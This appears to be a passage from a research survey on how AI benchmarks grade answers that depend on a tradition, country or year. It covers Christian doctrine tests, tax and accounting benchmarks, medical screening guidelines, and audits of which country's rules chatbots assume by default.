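The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, used a fixed answer key to test seven models for "theological reliability" (Graham, *AI Christian Benchmark*, 2025). G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), a presentation of the test, lists the seven questions, which come from popular Google searches and include "Does God exist?" and "Did Jesus raise from the dead?" Seven Christian scholars graded the answers against the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief, and historic Protestant confessions (Gloo, *Can We Trust AI with the Truth About Faith?*). DeepSeek R1 came first. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o presented Christianity as one option among several.

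A church is entitled to check whether a chatbot teaches what the church believes, but the questions don't specify that standard. They also differ in kind from the one about the funeral prayer. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i can each be right about what their own school requires. A Christian and an atheist disagree about whether the resurrection happened, and adding "for Christians" would turn the question into one about what Christians believe. A model can explain what the Nicene Creed teaches without endorsing it, which in Raz's terms is a detached answer. A grader who wants a plain "yes" is asking for a committed answer, so a model that gives only a detached one will lose marks even if it describes the creed accurately.

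Other projects avoid taking sides by measuring something else. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) put 150 everyday ethical questions to 27 models and scored only whether the answers mentioned religion. Researchers at Brigham Young University and three other universities reported that models rarely do, although most of the 1,125 Americans they surveyed expected it. Counting mentions cannot replace checking the content, because a model could mention religion in every answer and still give a Catholic the Baptist view. The researchers also found that models subtly encourage conversion to some faiths and discourage it to others. ICJS (2026), an institute for Islamic, Christian and Jewish studies, is preparing a benchmark of accuracy, tone and bias across religions.

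The test closest to the Islamic ones is FMG-Bench, which Chao (2026) presents in *When AI Is Your Pastor*. It tests 14 models on 120 scenarios, grouped by the kind of answer they need. Questions about core beliefs, such as the Trinity, have one right answer, taken from the historic creeds. Questions on which churches disagree, such as baptism, need an answer that is accurate for the tradition concerned. On matters such as the end times, the model should avoid sounding too certain. In pastoral cases, such as domestic abuse, it should put safety before doctrine.

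Serious errors cap the score, which runs from 0 to 100. A reply that denies a core belief can't score above 49, and one that misrepresents a named tradition on a disputed doctrine can't score above 74. This is stricter than a rubric in which the conclusion is one criterion among many, but much more lenient than the joint scores in *CrossLex*, which give nothing for a wrong answer. If a Catholic couple ask whether to baptise their baby, a reply that gives the Baptist advice to wait could still score up to 74, though it would be of little use to them.

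Only 16 of the scenarios concern a single named tradition. On these, models averaged 87.8 with no special instructions, 90.1 with general guidance on giving religious advice, and 91.2 when the instructions also stated the user's tradition. Most of the gain came from the general guidance. With so few scenarios, the additional gain of about one point from stating the tradition could easily be noise.

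The judges were language models, and Chao had not yet compared their marks with those of human reviewers. As a stopgap, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist and an Eastern Orthodox Christian. These simulated reviewers gave lower marks than the judges in 92% of comparisons, by about nine points on average. They also agreed closely with one another about theological quality, but because one model played all five, this is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate reviewers would be.

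Chao openly describes the sorting scheme as Protestant. The scheme places the sacraments and the ordination of clergy among the matters on which faithful Christians may differ, but Catholic and Orthodox Christians consider them part of what the Church is. When a question is Catholic, the rubric accordingly marks down a reply that treats apostolic succession, the doctrine that bishops inherit their authority from the apostles, as a private opinion. But a question that doesn't mention a tradition is still sorted by the Protestant scheme. Before a test builder can write one key for some questions and several for others, somebody has to decide which questions Christians may disagree about, and the churches disagree about that too.

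## Tax, accounting and medical standards

In tax, unlike religious practice, nobody disputes who makes the rules. A legislature sets the rates, a tax office publishes them, and most questions about an ordinary person's tax have a single figure as the answer. That figure depends on where the person lives, the tax year, and personal details such as marriage. If a model assumes the wrong country or year, it still produces a figure that is exact to the dollar. When an answer about a contract relies on the wrong country's law, an unfamiliar word such as "disaffirm" may make the reader suspicious, but a bare number contains no such clue.

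### One salary, several correct figures

Suppose an American employee earned $47,900 in 2024, had no other income, and asks how much federal income tax is due before credits. American taxpayers first subtract a standard deduction, which depends on their filing status. A head of household (roughly, an unmarried person who keeps a home for a child or other dependant) deducts $21,900, which leaves $26,000 to tax. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025), in *TaxCalcBench*, reproduce part of the official tax table from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, which puts the tax on that amount at $2,792. The IRS's deductions and rates give different results for other statuses and for the following year:

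| Filing status and year | Standard deduction | Taxable income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of household, 2024 | $21,900 | $26,000 | $2,792 |
| Single, 2024 | $14,600 | $33,300 | $3,767 |
| Married, filing jointly, 2024 | $29,200 | $18,700 | $1,873 |
| Head of household, 2025 | $23,625 | $24,275 | $2,573 |

The first three rows apply the same law to different facts, because marriage is a fact about the taxpayer, while the last row applies a different year's law. A model can still get the 2025 return wrong when the tax year is specified, because Congress raised that year's deduction in July 2025. A model that learned the rules in the spring would use the earlier amount, $22,500, and calculate a tax of $2,711.

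In Britain, the part of the country matters too. An employee in England who earned £47,900 in the tax year from April 2024 to April 2025 paid nothing on the first £12,570 and 20% on the rest:

0.20 × (47,900 − 12,570) = £7,066

Scotland sets its own rates on wages. A Scottish employee had the same tax-free allowance, then paid 19% on the next £2,306, 20% on the next £11,685, 21% on the next £17,101 and 42% on the remaining £4,238:

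438.14 + 2,337.00 + 3,591.21 + 1,779.96 = £8,146.31

The Scottish employee paid the same tax office £1,080 more. The rates depend on where the employee's main home is, so someone who lives just south of the border and works in Edinburgh pays the English amount. A chatbot therefore can't work out the tax for a user who says only "I'm in the UK."

### How close is close enough

A test builder has to decide how far an answer may be from the right figure. SARA, a 2020 dataset by Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, contains 376 short cases based on nine simplified sections of the American tax code. Where a case asks for the tax owed, an answer counts as right if it is off by less than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater. This margin matches the American threshold at which an individual's underpayment becomes "substantial" and can bring a penalty. It is far too wide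 for a modest salary, since all four figures in the table above would pass as the 2024 head of household's tax.

SARA specifies the legal framework by supplying its text. The basic method in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), which builds on this line of work, puts all the statutes into the prompt with the facts and the question. The model only has to apply the rules supplied, without working out which country's law applies or what it was in a given year. Strong memorization of the real tax code may lead it to the wrong answer.

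Bock and colleagues, at the tax software company Column Tax, were much stricter. They tested models on 51 invented federal returns for 2024, all for taxpayers in states with no income tax. A return counted as correct only if every line they checked was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32.35% of returns correct, or 51.96% when each line could be off by up to $5. It got 81.22% of the individual lines exactly right.

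The IRS tells people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to look up their tax in its table, and many of the near misses came from calculating the tax from the brackets instead. For the head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the percentage for each bracket and got $2,789, which is $3 too low. The table works in steps of $50, so everyone from $26,000 up to $26,050 pays the tax on $26,025, and 12% of the extra $25 is $3.

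A $5 margin allows for that error and would still catch all the wrong assumptions in the table above, but it would miss some others. On $26,000 of taxable income, the IRS table lists the same tax, $2,891, for a single person and a married person filing separately, so a model could confuse the two filing statuses and still get that line right.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made a less obvious mistake about dates when calculating a health insurance tax credit. It compared the taxpayer's income with the official 2024 poverty line, $15,060, but the credit for tax year 2024 uses the 2023 poverty line, $14,580.

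The models in that test are now old. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* tests current ones on 55 invented federal tax cases for 2025. The model receives some of the taxpayer's facts, a collection of IRS guidance and an empty workbook for the return. It must get the rest of the facts by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. A certified accountant reviewed all the cases and chose the key fields for scoring.

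Claude Opus 5.5 got every key field right in 64.0% of cases, the highest share of the nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got 91.9% of the key fields right and reached the correct final outcome of the return most often, in 81.8% of cases. Since it got every key field right in at most 64.0% of cases, it must have reached the correct outcome with at least one key field wrong in at least 17.8%. In those cases, two mistakes may have cancelled out, or the wrong field may not have affected that year's tax.

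TaxLab is a good test of whether a model notices missing facts, but it can't test whether a model would ask which country the taxpayer lives in, because the model already has the American forms.

### Partial credit for longer answers

Company tax often needs a memo as well as a number, and graders usually mark a memo point by point. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 private test questions about American tax, mostly for corporations. Tax professionals wrote an average of 23.6 checks for each question and weighted them from 1 to 3. About 40% are "must-pass" checks, and failing any one of them brings the whole rubric score down to 0. Otherwise,

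task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

Citation quality is the share of cited sources that lead to a real, authoritative document. An answer that earns 90% of its points, with half its citations meeting that standard, scores 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5%. This method penalizes poor citations less than the Grounded Joint score in *CrossLex*, which gives zero to an answer with no matching citation. It is also less thorough, because a real New York statute counts as a good source even if the model cites it for a point about California.

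One public question compares New York and California. In both states, a partnership can choose to pay a state tax on its profits, and each partner then gets a credit against their own state income tax. The question is whether a partner in 2025 gets a refund if the credit is larger than the income tax they owe. Suppose the credit is $10,000 and the partner owes $6,000. New York refunds the other $4,000. California doesn't, but the partner can use it against tax in the next five years. The question names both states and the year, which is necessary because new provisions replace California's in 2026.

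Twelve of the 18 models scored 0. Eleven of them failed the same must-pass check, about how New York treats a partner who receives credits from more than one business, which the question doesn't mention. A model that was right about the refund in both states could therefore get the same score as one that had the two states reversed.

Must-pass checks stop an answer with the wrong conclusion from getting a high score through its other points, but they make the score depend heavily on which points the experts consider indispensable. Across the whole test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 77.64%, and passed every check on 49.22% of questions.

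Tests from other countries mostly cover one tax system each. *TaxPraBen* (2026) covers Chinese tax practice. *SteuerLLM* (2026) introduces SteuerEx, a set of real German university exam questions on six areas, including income tax, value-added tax and partnership tax. Training a model on German tax law helped more than making it bigger.

The exams come from several semesters, so a grader needs to know when each one took place. In December 2024, Germany raised the tax-free allowance for 2024 from €11,604 to €11,784, retroactive to January. A professor who set an exam in summer 2024 would have used the lower amount, so a model that uses the higher amount today is correct for 2024 but doesn't match the professor's answer key.

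### Tax law as a computer program

A programmer who turns a tax rule into code has to write down where and when it applies. Lawyers and computer scientists have translated parts of French law into a programming language called Catala. Their code sets the minimum wage at €11.27 an hour from 1 January through 30 April 2023 for workers who live in mainland France or one of several listed overseas territories. Mayotte, a French island in the Indian Ocean, isn't on the list and has its own lower rate. In this example, the framework f is the line of the program that specifies the place and dates.

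*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested whether models could translate legal provisions into code, one at a time, in areas such as housing benefit, inheritance and income tax. A scoring program then compared the models' code with a version written by humans. One of its measures, CodeBLEU, combines overlap in wording with similarity in structure and in how values pass between variables. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on the programming language Catala, averaged 61.2% on 89 provisions.

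Two of its answers show why similarity is a poor measure of legal accuracy. For the minimum wage, the model wrote "on or before 30 April" where the key had "before 1 May", which means the same, and the answer scored 91.9%. For a housing benefit rule, the model wrote that the amounts applied until the end of September 2023, when they should have stopped at the end of 2022. That answer scored 95.0%, although the program would have used outdated amounts for nine months.

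Graders could catch the second error by running both programs on a case from March 2023 and comparing the results. Lorenzo and colleagues had too few ready-made test cases to do that. They also note that the provision the model received didn't include the end date, so the model made one up. A sensible human translator would have looked for the later law that changed the amounts.

A programmer using Catala must also commit to one interpretation of the law. This makes the language well suited to calculating benefits but less suited to recording points on which lawyers disagree. An answer key would need a separate program for each defensible reading of a provision.

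### Advice for the wrong country

People rarely include the relevant law when they ask a chatbot about money. In 2026, Which?, a British consumer group, put 15 common personal finance questions to the free versions of five AI tools. The tools tended to answer with American information unless the question mentioned the UK.

One question was about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back over the previous 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally ask about any condition from at least the past two to five years. A British traveller who relied on the American answer might not mention a heart attack from the year before, and the insurer could then refuse to pay a claim.

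The tools were better at identifying missing personal facts. When the user asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, all five prompted for salary, and three also prompted for the deposit. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. The rate for a higher-rate taxpayer selling shares rose from 20% to 24% that month, so using the old rate understates the tax on a £10,000 taxable gain by £400.

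The published scores understate how serious wrong-country answers are. Each answer could earn up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, so an answer about American insurance could lose all 40 marks for accuracy and relevance and still get 60 out of 100. Gemini came first overall with 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity came last with 60%. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a fair objection to the ranking, but even fewer questions would be enough to show that the problem exists.

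An earlier Which? test, from September 2025, used 40 questions and six tools. In its best-known example, the researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The yearly limit for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. The question made it clear enough that British rules applied, so the mistake was accepting a false premise, much as some models accepted Abu Hanifa's eight conditions, rather than using the wrong country's rules.

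ChatGPT's answer to "Do I need travel insurance?" is a better example. The answer was that insurance is mandatory for visits to the Schengen states, a group of European countries without border checks between them. It is mandatory for travellers who need a visa, but according to Which?, UK residents don't need a visa. Under the "right anywhere" rule, the answer would get full marks. In *Can you trust AI?*, the group's longer article on the test, Laughlin adds that the tools often missed differences between the parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

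Darren Lewis, an accountant in Ontario, describes a similar case in CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season*. A business owner came to him with a tax plan from an AI tool and was confident it would work. The plan relied on American rules, so it wouldn't have applied to a Canadian resident and could have caused problems with the tax return.

The article's text came from Dext, a company that sells bookkeeping software. Dext's *Canadian businesses losing money to ChatGPT-style tax and financial advice, accountants warn* (2026) reports that half of the 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers surveyed knew of businesses that had lost money because of wrong AI advice. The article misreports this as half of businesses having lost money. An accountant with 200 clients would answer yes if just one of them had lost money this way, and several accountants may have the same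 business in mind.

*Accountants are swamped with AI tax slop* (Balakrishnan, 2026) reports that only 7% of the survey's respondents had never come across a mistake by a public AI tool. Among those who had, 44% spent up to three hours a month correcting such errors and another 38% spent four to ten. Most of the errors concerned things like business expenses and payroll, and there is no separate figure for advice based on the wrong country's rules. These reports show that such advice reaches real taxpayers, but not how often. Measuring that requires a systematic comparison such as *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026).

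### One project, two profits

In accounting, the framework can affect how profitable a company appears in a given year. Listed companies in the European Union, Britain and many other places use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), while American companies use US generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The two frameworks treat product development costs differently.

Suppose a manufacturer spends $4 million on research for a new pump and then $6 million on developing it, all in one year. Under IFRS, the research is an expense, but the company must record development costs as an asset once the project meets certain conditions, including that the product is technically feasible, that the company intends to finish it and can do so, and that it will probably bring in money later. The company then spreads the cost of the asset over the product's life. Under US GAAP, the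 whole $10 million is an expense straight away.

If the project met the conditions before the development spending began, the pump was ready at the end of the year, and the company expects to sell it for five years, the expenses in millions of dollars are

| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS | 4.0 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| US GAAP | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

If the company earned $15 million in the first year before these costs, it would report a pre-tax profit of $11 million under IFRS and $5 million under US GAAP, with the same cash in the bank under both.

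Some answers are wrong whichever accounting framework applies. US GAAP requires companies to record some software development costs as an asset, so it is false that American companies can never treat development costs this way. A grader whose key for US GAAP is simply "treat it as an expense" would mark a correct answer about software as wrong.

Knowing the country doesn't always settle which standard applies. Foreign companies listed in New York may report under IFRS, and Japan lets its listed companies choose among four sets of standards.

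Professional exams name the accounting standard, either in the syllabus or in the question. The American CPA exam for accountants covers US GAAP in its financial reporting section. The main papers of the ACCA, an accountancy body based in London, follow IFRS. The CFA exams for investment analysts cover both, and their questions often include a phrase such as "under IFRS". As with the bar exam, anyone who reuses CPA questions to test models has to name the standard too. This is less of a problem for tests that supply a document. FinanceBench, a 2023 set of questions about companies' filings with the American securities regulator, uses documents that normally identify the accounting standard.

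### A difference of rule or of evidence

Doctors in different countries also follow different guidelines, but a medical guideline is partly a claim about what works. Consider a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms and no family history of breast cancer who asks whether she should have a mammogram. Since 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of experts, has recommended one every two years from 40 to 74. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) routinely invites women every three years from about 50 until they turn 71. So

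- g(q, United States) = yes, every two years
- g(q, United Kingdom) = no routine screening until about 50

The two countries have access to the same research. In the UK Age trial, researchers randomly assigned about 160,000 women to yearly mammograms from around age 40 or to usual care. Over the first ten years, the death rate from breast cancers found before the women reached the regular programme was about a quarter lower in the screened group. Few women die of breast cancer in their forties, so this reduction amounts to a small number of lives per thousand women. A panel has to weigh those lives against false alarms, treatment for cancers that would never have caused harm, and the cost.

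The woman's question can mean several things, and they need different answer keys. If she wants to know whether the NHS will invite her at 45, the answer depends on the NHS's rules, and new research changes it only if the NHS changes its programme. Whether screening at 45 would lower her risk of dying of breast cancer is a question of evidence, and the answer doesn't depend on which country she is in. "Should I have one?" combines that evidence with a judgment about how much benefit justifies the harm and expense.

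One way to separate the parts is to imagine that both countries knew exactly what screening does. They would no longer disagree about its effects, but they might still choose different starting ages because they have different budgets or weigh false alarms differently. British and American tax rates would still differ as much as they do now, and so would the two treatments of the pump, because neither difference comes from a mistake about the facts.

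The answer "In America, screening at 45 reduces deaths, but in Britain it doesn't" ties each conclusion to a country, which is right for a binding rule but makes no sense for a medical effect. The biology is the same in both countries, even though their guidelines differ. For a question of evidence, the key should contain the best-supported answer and its uncertainty, and a grader shouldn't credit a mistaken view just because a national guideline still contains it.

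Local conditions are a separate case because they are facts about the patient's surroundings, so they belong in q. For example, if the bacteria in a region commonly resist an antibiotic, a doctor there should prescribe another one. Doctors in Lagos and Oslo could therefore follow the same guideline and correctly give different advice.

### Giving marks for asking

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, rewards models for taking account of such details. They worked with 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, to create 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria for marking the replies. One group of 1,097 conversations covers global health, including how advice should change with local diseases, resources and medical practice. Another 594 conversations test whether a model seeks missing information when necessary.

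Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the physicians wrote criteria for the particular conversation. A language model decides which ones a reply meets, a judgment on which physicians themselves often differ. The score is

score = points earned / total of all positive points

An invented rubric for the 45-year-old's question might have these criteria:

- asks where she lives: +7
- explains that countries start screening at different ages: +5
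- asks about symptoms and family history: +5
- presents one country's schedule as if it applied everywhere: −6

The answer "Yes, all women need one every two years from 40" scores −6 out of 17 (−35%), while the reply "Where do you live, and do you have any symptoms or family history?" scores 12 (71%). Unlike most of the rules for the phone-call question, this one gives points for asking on the first turn.

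A reply that gave the correct American and British schedules, labeled by country, would earn only the 5 points for explaining the difference, or 29%. If the schedules earned 12 points and asking earned 5, that reply would outscore one that only asked. Whoever writes the criteria therefore decides whether a model should ask or cover several countries, and a low score may reflect that choice more than a gap in the model's medical knowledge.

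When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 60%. Models generally did better at recognising emergencies than at seeking context or adapting to local conditions. The overall score combines all of these, so the separate scores for seeking context and adapting to local conditions are more useful for framework-dependent questions.

PRBench applies a similar method to law and finance. Akyürek and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2025) recruited 182 professionals, including lawyers and chartered financial analysts, who wrote 1,100 tasks inspired by their own work and 19,356 criteria for marking the answers. The tasks involve 114 countries and territories and 47 American jurisdictions. On the hardest tasks, the best of 20 models scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law.

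This coverage is much broader than that of most legal tests, and experts can write criteria for the rule that applies to a client in their own jurisdiction. But it is also thin. An even split over 114 countries would give each fewer than ten tasks, and because so many of the jurisdictions are American, some countries probably have only one or two. The tasks also differ from place to place, so scores for different countries are as hard to compare as those on Ovcharov's court decisions.

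## Which country's rules models assume when none is named

Cases like the British traveller's American insurance advice show that models assume a country when none is named, but not how often they do so or which country they assume. To measure this, researchers write questions whose answers depend on a country's rules, remove everything that points to a country, and infer from each reply which country's rules (f) it relies on. *IslamicMMLU* did much the same for schools of Islamic law.

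The institutions named in a reply are the best evidence of which country's rules a model has assumed. A reply about income tax that mentions the IRS is based on US rules, while one that mentions HMRC, the British tax office, is based on British rules. A number alone is less reliable because two countries may share it. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues point out in *Location Not Found* (2026) that a legal drinking age of 21 could refer to either the United States or Indonesia.

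### The same prompts in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh tested whether the language of a question affects which country's rules a model assumes. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming any country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese.

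Four American and three Chinese models answered all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions, giving 2,520 answers. The researchers either added no instruction, told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, or told it to give only its "single best response".

One bilingual annotator labelled all the responses by hand without knowing which model wrote each one. A second person relabelled 150 and chose the same label for 125, a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Wang and Suresh didn't use a language model as the judge because it might make the same assumptions as the models under test.

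The table combines their results for all seven models. Each row covers 420 answers, and the figures are percentages.

| Instruction | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 46.2 | 25.5 |
| None | Chinese | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 28.1 | 45.2 |
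| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4 | 45.2 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| Give one answer | English | 74.5 | 0.7 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 42.9 |

With no instruction, 72% of the answers in English compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give one answer, models used US rules in 74.5% of the English cases. In Chinese, the same instruction raised the overall share of answers using Chinese rules only from 51.0% to 53.3%. That share rose from 42.9% to 58.8% for American models and fell from 61.7% to 46.1% for Chinese models. Many of the answers in Chinese remained general, since a general statement is also a single answer.

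The country whose rules a model assumed depended much more on the prompt's language than on the developer's nationality. When asked in English for one answer, the Chinese companies' models used US rules 81.1% of the time, while the American companies' models did so 69.6% of the time. Two American models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, never used US rules when the prompt was in Chinese. Someone in California who asks about overtime in Chinese is therefore more likely to get an answer based on Chinese labour law than on American law.

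All seven models showed this pattern under all three conditions, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is less certain. With no instruction, asking in Chinese instead of English raised the American models' use of Chinese rules by 42.5 points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65.

### What the prompts leave out and leave in

People who need help rarely type a noun phrase like "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", which reads like an encyclopedia heading and may invite an overview of several countries. A tenant is more likely to write that the landlord has kept £900, and to say where the flat is if the model asks. The rates in the table could therefore be too high or too low for real conversations. The audit also covers only two languages, and Wang and Suresh didn't study users, so it doesn't show how many people notice the wrong country's rules or act on them.

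Some clues to the country also remained in the prompts after editing. The English prompts use American spelling and vocabulary, such as "labor unions" where a British writer would put "trade unions". The Chinese prompts are in simplified characters, which mainland China and Singapore use but Taiwan and Hong Kong don't. One mentions *xingzheng fuyi*, "administrative reconsideration", a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law. The apparent default may partly be a sensible inference from these clues. Rerunning the English prompts with British wording would show how much the clues matter.

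The labels also don't separate stated assumptions from unstated ones. A reply that begins "In the United States" gets the same label as one that presents American rules as if they applied everywhere, although only the second is likely to mislead a reader in Toronto. The audit found that 74.5% of answers relied on US rules, but it doesn't measure the smaller share that could mislead someone.

### Questions from real users

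In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) counted only unstated assumptions. They collected 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots, mostly about money, health, law, politics, security, and morals or religion. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them with and without web search.

Under the rubric, when a question gives no clue to the country, an answer fails if it presents American institutions, laws or dollar amounts as though they applied to everyone. It passes if it clearly says the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. One user asked, "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" A reply that recommends the IRS and the county assessor's office without mentioning the United States fails.

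The share of answers that failed was 9.13% without web search and 13.13% with it. With search, Claude's failure rate rose from about 10% to 21% and GPT-5.4's from about 4% to 9%, while Gemini's fell from about 14% to 9%. The paper lists the changes for Claude and GPT-5.4 as not significant, but the researchers tested only whether search lowered the failure rate, so the test could not detect a rise of any size.

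The language model GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. The paper reports its precision as 0.87 and its recall as 0.75 over all the criteria, which also cover flattery and missing disclaimers, among other things. For a judge, precision normally means the share of the failures it marks that are real, and recall means the share of real failures it marks. But the paper's appendix lists these figures for a different judge, Qwen3.6-27B, and gives GPT-5.4-mini a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84.

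On the American default alone, both judges had precision of 0.72 and recall of 0.82, based on 31 answers. The two human annotators agreed poorly on this criterion, with kappa of 0.28 at first and 0.40 after discussing their differences. The 9% and 13% are therefore rough estimates.

They also can't be compared with the 74.5% from the other audit. Wang and Suresh would label the reply "In the United States, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour" as US, whereas Ceron and colleagues would pass it. All 60 of Wang and Suresh's prompts depend on the country, but many real questions don't. Answers to the WildSEEK question "Foods high in protein", for example, will nearly always pass. If a third of the questions depended on the country and all the failures were among them, a 9% failure rate overall would be 27% for that third. The models in WildSEEK also weren't told to give a single answer.

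An answer that fails in WildSEEK may still be right for the person who asked, because many people who use chatbots in English are American. The rubric covers only American defaults, so an answer that applies British law without saying so passes.

### Twelve languages

Mor-Lan and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 languages. They asked 32 models 44 questions, such as "What is the national emergency phone number?", and compared the replies with the correct answers for 49 countries. In languages other than English, half of the replies included the American answer. Some of that is coincidence, because other countries sometimes have the same rule. They subtracted the share that coincidence would produce:

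US bias = observed share − expected share = 0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24

Mor-Lan and colleagues' result seems to contradict Wang and Suresh, who found US rules in at most 2.4% of answers to Chinese prompts. But Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every reply that presented the American answer as valid, even if it was one of several listed. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. It replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5%.

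The measure therefore counts some good answers as biased. When a Korean speaker asked for the international phone code, the model replied that it depends on the location and listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. That is a correct conditional answer that ties each code to its country, so a binding rule would give it full marks. The American excess was also much smaller, at 5 points, for the questions grouped under law, though there were only three.

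Where several countries share a language, the models favoured the larger ones. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina came up more often than they would if all countries were treated equally, and answers for Honduras and Bolivia came up less often. In English, answers for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia came up less often. Asking in Spanish therefore narrows down the country, but a Honduran may still get Mexico's rule.

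*LUCid* (2026), a study of personalised answers, also reports that models given no information about the user mostly give American or other Western answers to questions that depend on location. But in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities when the prompt gave no cultural context.

### A default without a named country

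All these methods need something in the reply that identifies a country. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found signs of a default in replies that didn't identify one. Wong described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The 38-year-old patient had had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The model had to choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

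The model chose the emergency room in 30% of the English runs and none of the Japanese or Hindi ones, although it rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. It never mentioned a country in its reasons. When Wong added to the English prompt that the patient was in Tokyo, the rate fell to 6.7%. The rate was 36.7% when Wong had the Japanese prompt translated into English, so the model hadn't simply misunderstood the Japanese.

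Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's medical habits. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the advice still differed by language when the prompt named the country. With a sentence placing the patient in the United States, the emergency room rate was 40% in English, 46.7% in Japanese and 96.7% in Chinese. Wong also tested only one model and one set of symptoms, and had no doctors' decisions to compare the advice with.

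Even so, the result exposes a gap in the other audits. Wang and Suresh would label such advice as referring to no particular country because it names no institution, so some of the answers they label general may follow one country's practice.

### Exam questions translated into English

If language is a clue to the country, translating a question into English should remove the clue and lower the score. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, supply data that seem to fit. Their benchmark has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated each question into English and sorted them all into four types:

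- **Region-agnostic:** the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics.
- **Region-conditional:** the answer changes with the country, as with speed limits and voting ages.
- **Region-anchored:** the question is about a widely documented fact, such as a country's capital.
- **Region-embedded:** the question is about a fact known mainly from local sources, such as the name of a traditional instrument.

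The second type corresponds to framework-dependent questions. The sorting is fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 questions, two people chose the same type as GPT-5.5 an average of 79.5% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 got 75.9% of the region-conditional questions right in the original language and 67.7% in English. Its score on region-agnostic questions barely changed, from 77.0% to 76.0%. Perhaps a question about speed limits written in Polish suggests that Polish rules apply, and the model applies some other country's rules when the same question is in English. Romanou and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, although they mention that a model may get region-conditional questions wrong by defaulting to the wrong jurisdiction.

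The inference is weak because translation didn't remove the main clue. In both the original and the English version, the instructions to the model began with the name of the country the question came from.

The other question types are also a problem for it. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost when the questions were in English.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
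|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −1.0 | −8.2 | −1.1 | −6.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −5.6 | −8.0 | −4.7 | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.7 | −4.6 | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 | −6.8 |

A region-embedded question has one fixed answer, so a model can't get it wrong by applying another country's rule. Yet three of the four models lost more on these questions than on region-conditional ones. Only Claude's results fit the inference. The other three lost only 1.5 to 2.4 points more on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones.

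Translation is a simpler explanation. Legal terms and the names of local customs often have no exact English equivalent, and a model may recall a fact more easily in the language its training data used for it. Some translations may also be wrong, since people didn't check them all.

A default could still play some part, because naming a country doesn't always override it. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in the prompt, the models with the best scores made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the American answer. Running the English versions of the exam questions with and without the country's name would test the inference properly, as would checking whether the wrong options models choose are correct under American law.

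### Possible causes

Wang and Suresh discuss several possible causes, including training text, human feedback and hidden localisation, but say their audit can't separate them. None of the other studies isolates a cause either, though some of their results are relevant.

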